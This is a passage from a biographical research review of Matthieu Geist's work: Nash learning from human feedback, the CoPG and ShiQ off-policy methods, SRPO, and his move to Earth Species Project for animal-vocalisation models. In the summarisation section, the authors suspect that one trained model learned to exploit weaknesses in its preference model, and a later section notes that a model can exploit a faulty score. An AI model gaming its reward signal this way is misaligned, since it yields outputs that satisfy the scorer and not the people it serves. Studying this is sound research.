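Reward models have clear advantages. Scoring ten answers takes ten evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 45. Reward models also help when few answers have been compared. If people prefer A to B and B to C, a reward model predicts that they will prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared A with C. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can also be used to maximise the score.

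But that prediction can be wrong for a group, even when each member is consistent. Suppose that three people rank three answers as follows.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the training data contain all three answers equally often, each answer wins half of its comparisons, so the best-fitting scores are equal. Equal scores predict 50% for every pair, but the true figure is always 67% or 33%.

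The scores also depend on which answers the data happen to contain. Munos and colleagues proved that this occurs whenever the Bradley-Terry model does not fit the preferences exactly. In the example, leaving one answer almost entirely out of the data is enough to produce a clear winner, and each omission produces a different one:

| Answers in the data | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
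| All equally common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C very rare | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0 |
| A very rare | 0 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| B very rare | −0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |

This matters because developers often collect new judgements after each round of training. By then the model's answers have changed, and the old scores may no longer apply to them.

Even when single scores fit people's preferences perfectly, people don't always prefer the policy with the highest average score if a penalty or other constraint limits the choice. In one of the paper's examples, a policy gives an answer worth 2.20 a third of the time and an answer worth 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.73. Another policy always gives an answer worth 0.69, and people prefer it in 50.5% of comparisons despite its lower average.

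### A game between two policies

Munos and colleagues replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first answer. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, this estimate would not depend on how often each answer appears in the data, but with limited data it does, because the model will be less accurate on answers that are poorly represented there.

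A preference model does not identify the best answer, so the team defined the goal as a game. Two players each choose a policy, which produces an answer, and each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer that player's answer. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. Because the game is symmetrical, a policy that forms an equilibrium with itself wins at least half the time against any other.

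In the cycle of A, B and C, any single answer loses two times in three to one of the others. The equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. Against this mixture, A ties with A, beats B two times in three and beats C one time in three, which averages to 50%. The same holds for B and C, so nothing beats the mixture more than half the time.

The equilibrium also changes smoothly with people's opinions. If A beat B 64% of the time instead of 67%, B would have the highest score, and at 69%, A would. Moving from 64% to 69% would switch training that maximised the score from always giving B to always giving A, but it would lower A's share in the equilibrium only from 35% to 32%.

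RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, which also produces a mixture of answers, but the proportions reflect those of the original model. If that model gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, and all three score equally, training leaves those proportions unchanged. A policy that always answers C would then win against this mixture 62% of the time.

Nash learning includes the penalty as well. If μ is the original model and τ the strength of the penalty, the first player's payoff becomes

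P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π‖μ) + τ KL(π′‖μ).

Each player's score falls as it moves further from the original model and rises as its opponent does. Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium. For the 80/10/10 model and τ = 0.05, the equilibrium policy answers A about 45% of the time, B about 13% and C about 42%. Always answering C still beats this policy, but only 55% of the time.

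### The Nash-MD algorithm

The obvious way to find the equilibrium is to let a policy compete with itself and improve. But in a cycle it may chase A, then C, then B without settling. Older methods avoid this by averaging all past policies, which is impractical when each one is a large language model. The team's algorithm, Nash-MD (for mirror descent), needs only the current policy π and the original model μ. Each round has two steps, with step size η:

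1. Blend the two models into an opponent, m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Raise the probability of answers that do well against it, π_new(y) ∝ m(y) exp(η P(y ≻ m)).

The second step applies the KL formula from Geist's earlier work, with the blend as the reference and the chance of winning as the value. In the first round for the 80/10/10 model, C has a 62% chance of beating the blend, A 50% and B 38%. With η = 1, C's share rises from 10% to 11.2%, while B's falls to 8.9%.

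Munos and colleagues proved that, with suitably shrinking steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T rounds is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)). This bound applies to the latest policy, so there is no need to store or average earlier ones. But the bound grows quickly as the penalty τ shrinks. With τ = 0.1, the bound takes about 8,000 rounds to fall to 0.1.

The theorem also assumes that the program can update the probability of every possible answer exactly, which no language model can do. The practical version generates one answer from the current model and one from the blend, and uses the preference model to compare them. It then takes a small policy gradient step in a regularised form that the paper credits to Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin's 2019 theory. It also blends the two models one word at a time, which is not the same as blending their probabilities for whole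 answers. A separate setting, β, controls the original model's share of the blend.

### The summarisation experiment

The team tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model and a preference model of the same size on 92,820 human comparisons. They trained an RLHF baseline and several Nash versions for 10,000 steps each, all starting from the same supervised model. They compared these models two at a time by having PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google language model, judge 2,000 pairs of summaries, which gives a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

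| Opponent during training | β | Wins against supervised model | Wins against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current model itself | 0 | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Blend | 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Blend | 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Blend | 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Blend | 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Blend | 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| Blend | 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| The supervised model | 1 | 94.3% | 14.8% |

RLHF beat the supervised model 99.0% of the time, the highest rate of any model. Blending in a small share of the original model worked best, and the version with β = 0.125 beat every other model. The version trained only against the supervised model beat it least often. Munos and colleagues suspected that this version had learned to exploit weaknesses in the preference model.

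The 59.8% is weak evidence that Nash learning is better than RLHF. It is the best result from several settings, the two methods relied on different learned models, and no human judged the summaries. Munos and colleagues wrote that the experiment was meant to show that the method could work in practice, and that a fair comparison would need larger tests.

A follow-up, *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* (2024), by Munos, Piot and others, extended the approach to conversations with several turns. In a test environment with a known reward, its algorithm performed as well as one that used the reward directly.

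### Are cycles common enough to matter?

Nash learning takes more computation than RLHF, because training must generate a second answer for comparison and the preference model must process both. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends largely on how often a single score fails to capture people's preferences.

The summarisation data suggest that the departures are small. The preference model matched human judgements about 78% of the time at its best, and the reward model about 76%. But the test included only judgements made with high confidence, and cycles are more likely where people disagree. One trained model also beat all the others, which shows that there can be a clear winner even when Nash learning's main advantage has no effect.

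Later work gives more reason to expect preference cycles. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) connects them to the Condorcet paradox in voting theory, in which the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that observed cycles in real human preferences. Neither point shows how many prompts cycles affect.

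Researchers also disagree about what a model should do when preferences form a cycle. The Stackelberg paper notes that if no answer has majority support against all the others, the Nash solution has to be random, even without a KL penalty. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that a single fixed answer misrepresents a divided group, which supports using a mixture of answers. But Nash learning does not always protect minorities. If 51% of people prefer A to B and 49% prefer B to A, the equilibrium without a penalty is to give A every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* therefore proposes that a policy should reflect the sizes of the groups that hold each view.

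Mixtures have another weakness when the disagreement is between people. In the example with three people, the even mixture gives each person their favourite answer only a third of the time. A model that took the person's identity as input could use an ordinary score for each person and give them their favourite answer every time.

Researchers have continued to develop the game and alternatives to it. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the game to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps the pairwise comparisons but replaces the game with a random process that moves between answers. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a part that a ranking can express and a cyclic part that it can't, so developers don't have to choose one or the other for all prompts.

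## Cohere and Earth Species Project, 2024 to 2026

Geist left Google for Cohere in 2024. His Earth Species Project profile, *Matthieu Geist*, gives no dates for his time there, but his papers narrow them down. On 27 June 2024 he submitted *Contrastive Policy Gradient* (Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024), which lists a Cohere email address for him. A version of *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) dated 7 July 2025 lists him at Earth Species Project and describes his work on the paper as done at Cohere.

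Most of his closest colleagues at Cohere were people he had already published with. Pietquin directed reinforcement learning research there from December 2023 to December 2024, according to his page in The Org, an online staff directory. ML Anthology lists papers from 2021 that Geist wrote with Yannis Flet-Berliac and Nathan Grinsztajn, and three from 2024 on robust reinforcement learning with Pierre Clavier. Grinsztajn started at Cohere in Paris in April 2024. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar co-wrote the Nash learning paper. Florian Strub worked on both *Contrastive Policy Gradient* and *ShiQ*.

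### Training on existing answers

Both papers address a limitation of policy gradient methods, which need answers from the current model. The model has to keep writing new answers as it learns, which takes a lot of computation. Developers also have large collections of answers written by people or older models, which they can score automatically, and they would like to train on this off-policy data instead.

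The textbook correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each answer's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. An answer that the old model gave 1% of the time and the current model gives 20% of the time counts 20 times. As the two models drift apart, a few answers with very large ratios can dominate training and make it unstable. PPO limits the ratio but still needs answers from a fairly recent version of the model. Importance sampling also fails for text that people wrote, because nobody knows how probable a given answer was.

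Direct alignment methods avoid these difficulties by learning from a fixed set of answer pairs in which someone has marked the better answer. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Azar, Munos, Piot and others developed another, identity preference optimisation (IPO). Neither needs a reward model, but both learn only which answer was marked better, so they can't make full use of a numerical score, such as the entailment probability in Geist's 2023 work on summaries.

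### Contrastive Policy Gradient

Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG) trains on fixed pairs, as direct alignment does, but uses the scores. It starts from the usual objective of a high score with a KL penalty. For a single answer y, the penalised score is

S(y) = R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Here R(y) is the answer's score, π is the model in training, π_ref is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, or log-ratio, measures how much more likely the answer has become.

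By the KL formula from Geist's earlier work, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β). Under that policy, S(y) is the same number for every answer to a given prompt. Computing the number would require a sum over all possible answers, but it cancels when one subtracts the penalised score of one answer from that of another. CoPG therefore takes two answers to the same prompt and minimises

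(S(y) − S(y′))².

Suppose that the answers score 0.8 and 0.3, and β is 0.5. At the start the model is identical to the original, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.5² = 0.25. It falls to zero when the log-ratios differ by (0.8 − 0.3)/0.5 = 1. If these are the only two possible answers and the original model gave each half the time, training ends here:

| Answer | Score | Final probability | Log-ratio | Penalised score |
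|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 73% | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Second | 0.3 | 27% | −0.62 | 0.61 |

With the same β, IPO's target difference is 1 whenever the first answer wins, even if the scores are 0.80 and 0.79. CoPG's target would be 0.02 in that case.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the answer with the higher penalised score and lowers that of the other. This is a policy gradient with an unusual baseline, a number that the method subtracts from every score. When the answers come from the current model, the choice of baseline affects only the noise in training. With off-policy data, it also affects which policy training converges to. Flet-Berliac and colleagues showed that the right baseline is the average penalised score of the answers in the data. They proved that the best policy is then the only solution, provided that the data source can produce exactly the answers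 that the original model can. If both answers are sampled from the current model, the step is the same as in REINFORCE leave-one-out, an established on-policy method.

A small experiment with three actions shows why the baseline matters. The original policy chose each action equally often, β was 0.5, and the data consisted mostly of the worst action.

| Action | Reward | Share of data | Reward × share | Probability under best policy |
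|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 7.5% | 0.19 | 70.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 12.5% | 0.25 | 25.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 80% | 0.80 | 3.5% |

Without a baseline, an ordinary policy gradient initially pushes each action up in proportion to its reward times its share of the data, which favours action 3. In the experiment, this made the policy worse than it was at the start. Subtracting the usual baseline, the current policy's expected reward, helped, but training still settled on the wrong policy. IPO also settled on the wrong policy, because it optimises a different objective, while CoPG reached the best one.

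The team then fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to summarise Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the ground truth. They trained DPO and IPO on the same pairs of summaries, labelling the summary with the higher reward as the preferred one. The researchers tried six values of β for each method and reran the best one, measuring rewards on 1,024 prompts. CoPG reached a higher reward than DPO or IPO, and did so sooner. On a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, it also achieved higher rewards while staying closer to the original model.

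When β was too low, CoPG became unstable and its reward dropped, but the loss on held-out data did not show this. Developers would have to generate and score new answers during training to notice it.

The experiments support the narrow conclusion that a developer who has a score does better to train on it than to convert it into preferences first. They do not establish that CoPG produces better summaries, since the reward model used for training also scored the results, and it matched human preferences on only 72.8% of held-out comparisons. Flet-Berliac and colleagues also did not compare CoPG with on-policy methods on language models, and wrote that a fair comparison would require letting CoPG use newly generated answers too.

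### ShiQ: logits as values

CoPG treats a whole answer as a single action, whereas ShiQ, short for "shifted Q", returns to the Bellman equation and treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action. A language model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token, then turns the logits into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each one by their sum. A regularised agent turns Q-values into a policy in much the same way, so one can try to train the logits as if they were Q-values.

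With a KL penalty, the Bellman equation for the best policy is

q(s, a) = r + β ln Σ π_ref(a′|s′) exp(q(s′, a′)/β),

where the sum runs over the next token a′, and the second term disappears after the last token. The best policy is proportional to π_ref exp(q/β). Clavier and colleagues changed this equation in three steps to suit language models.

First, they removed the need to run the original model alongside the new one when generating text. They included the original model's log-probabilities in the logits, ℓ = q/β + ln π_ref, so that a softmax over the logits gives the best policy. The idea comes from Munchausen reinforcement learning, in which the Q-network includes the previous policy.

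The second change concerns the starting point. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a model's logits can sit at any overall level. But the level matters in the Bellman equation. If every reward is zero, the original model is already the best policy, yet its logits generally violate the equation, and training would alter them for no benefit. Clavier and colleagues therefore measured everything relative to the original model. With v(s) = ln Σ exp ℓ(s, a) as the level of the logits in state s, the equation becomes

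β(ℓ(s, a) − ℓ_ref(s, a)) = r + β(v(s′) − v_ref(s′)).

With zero reward, the original logits now satisfy it exactly.

Finally, most scores arrive only at the end of an answer. A one-step equation passes information back by one token per update, so the score of a 300-token answer would take 300 updates to reach the first token. Adding up the equations from position t to the end makes the intermediate levels cancel:

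β(v(s_t) − v_ref(s_t)) = Σ [r_k − β ln(π(a_k|s_k)/π_ref(a_k|s_k))], summed over positions k from t to the end.

ShiQ minimises the squared difference between the two sides of its equation at every position in the answer. It needs no importance sampling because the equation holds for any answer, regardless of its source.

In the earlier example, the right-hand side at the first position is the penalised score, which should end up at 0.61 for both answers. CoPG makes the two scores equal to each other, while ShiQ can learn from a single answer because it makes each score equal to the left-hand side, which it computes from the logits.

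This loss is a form of Bellman residual, which Geist had found in 2017 to be a poor substitute for the mean value. With text, the next state is always the text so far plus the chosen token, so the bias that random transitions caused in KTD does not arise, although it could return in conversations where a user's reply is unpredictable. Coverage is still a problem. Clavier and colleagues proved that the best policy minimises their loss, but their proof that no other policy does requires data that cover every answer the original model could give. No real dataset does, so a model could fit the equation closely on the answers it has seen and still behave badly on others. The proof for CoPG makes a similar assumption.

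### Results for ShiQ

Clavier and colleagues first tested ShiQ on a five-by-five grid, where an agent learned from recorded paths. When the only reward was 7 points at the goal, ShiQ, CoPG and DPO all learned to reach it. When the researchers split the reward into 4 points at an intermediate square and 3 at the goal, only ShiQ consistently collected both. They attributed the difference to CoPG and DPO relying on a single reward for the whole path.

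They then fine-tuned Cohere's Command R7B on the helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and on UltraFeedback, another public collection of scored answers. ShiQ and CoPG achieved similar rewards and changed the original model by a similar amount, although ShiQ did so without using information about which answers were paired. On UltraFeedback, DPO achieved similar rewards but changed the model much more.

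On the dialogue data, removing the adjustment to the starting point raised the initial loss and lowered the final reward. Without the summing of equations, the model hardly learned from the score at the end. But a simpler version that applied the summed equation only at the start of each answer did as well as full ShiQ.

ShiQ's most favourable result came from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model must call software functions correctly over several turns. A program checks the outcome of each turn, so rewards arrive during the conversation. ShiQ earned more reward than multi-turn versions of CoPG and DPO, but the test set contained only 40 examples. With a sample that small, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The simpler version again matched full ShiQ, and Clavier and colleagues acknowledged that there was no reason to expect the full version to do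 better when rewards come by turn instead of by token.

### Choosing between the two methods

ShiQ can learn from data with one answer per prompt, such as a log of customer conversations with a rating for each, while CoPG needs two answers to the same prompt. ShiQ can also use rewards for individual tokens or turns, whereas CoPG uses only the total reward and doesn't distinguish which parts of an answer contributed to it.

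CoPG has an advantage when scores vary a lot between prompts. Adding 10 to the scores of both answers to a prompt leaves its loss unchanged, because the 10 cancels, while ShiQ would have to learn the increase through the level of its logits. This could matter if a scorer gives every answer to a hard prompt a low score, since ShiQ must learn how difficult each prompt is as well as which answers are good. CoPG also needs only the probability of each complete answer, so it does not depend on how a model produces its logits.

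The published results do not show whether CoPG or ShiQ is better, because the two tied on single answers and the multi-turn test was small. A larger test that rewards individual steps and includes the simpler version of ShiQ could show whether learning at every token helps. Comparing the methods on prompts of very different difficulty would test CoPG's advantage.

Both teams trained only on fixed data, so it is also unclear whether either method can compete with on-policy training when generating fresh answers is practical. Both methods also depend on a reliable score. Their only protection against a faulty one is the KL penalty, which limits how far a model can exploit it. Tang, Munos and others have since combined CoPG with a related single-answer method into an algorithm that learns from both on-policy and off-policy data.

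### Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization

Geist also worked at Cohere on a method for learning from preferences without scores. Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, trained a language model both to write answers and to revise them. Given a prompt and a draft, the reviser learns to produce an answer that people would prefer to the draft, while the writer learns to produce drafts that the reviser can hardly improve. This is a game, as in Nash learning, but Choi and colleagues showed that a single loss on a fixed set of preference pairs can train both roles. In theory, the solution does not depend on which model wrote the answers in the data or require the Bradley-Terry model. They trained on Reddit summaries and tested on XSum's news articles. After five revisions, an AI judge preferred the model's summaries to the human-written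 ones 90% of the time, which put the method 15% ahead of DPO. XSum's human summaries are a fairly low standard because they contain unsupported details, and each revision requires more computation. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult general prompts, the method won 56% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

### Earth Species Project

After Cohere, Geist moved to Earth Species Project. He is on leave from his professorship in Lorraine. Pietquin was already at Earth Species Project, where The Org lists him as visiting faculty and AI research director from September 2023, before he joined Cohere.

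Earth Species Project develops general-purpose models of animal sounds and uses them to study how particular species communicate. Its *Meet the Researchers Building the Foundations of Animal Language Processing* (2026) describes some of the research behind this approach. Eklavya Sarkar, a postdoctoral researcher there, has shown that models trained on human speech can help tell individual animals apart by their calls. He now hopes the field will look beyond sound, and names reinforcement learning among the methods that could help.

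*AVEX: What Matters for Animal Vocalization Encoding* appeared at ICLR in 2026. It has 17 authors, including Pietquin, with Marius Miron first and Geist last. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists the 2025 preprint as *What Matters for Bioacoustic Encoding*. An encoder turns a recording into numbers that summarise its features. Researchers can use these numbers to train a small classifier, for example to recognise species, which usually takes far fewer labelled recordings than training a model from scratch. Earth Species Project has released AVEX as an open-source package.

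Geist has also continued to publish on reinforcement learning outside animal communication. His 2025 papers include work on imitating several interacting agents, on robot navigation and on digging in regolith, the loose material that covers the Moon's surface.
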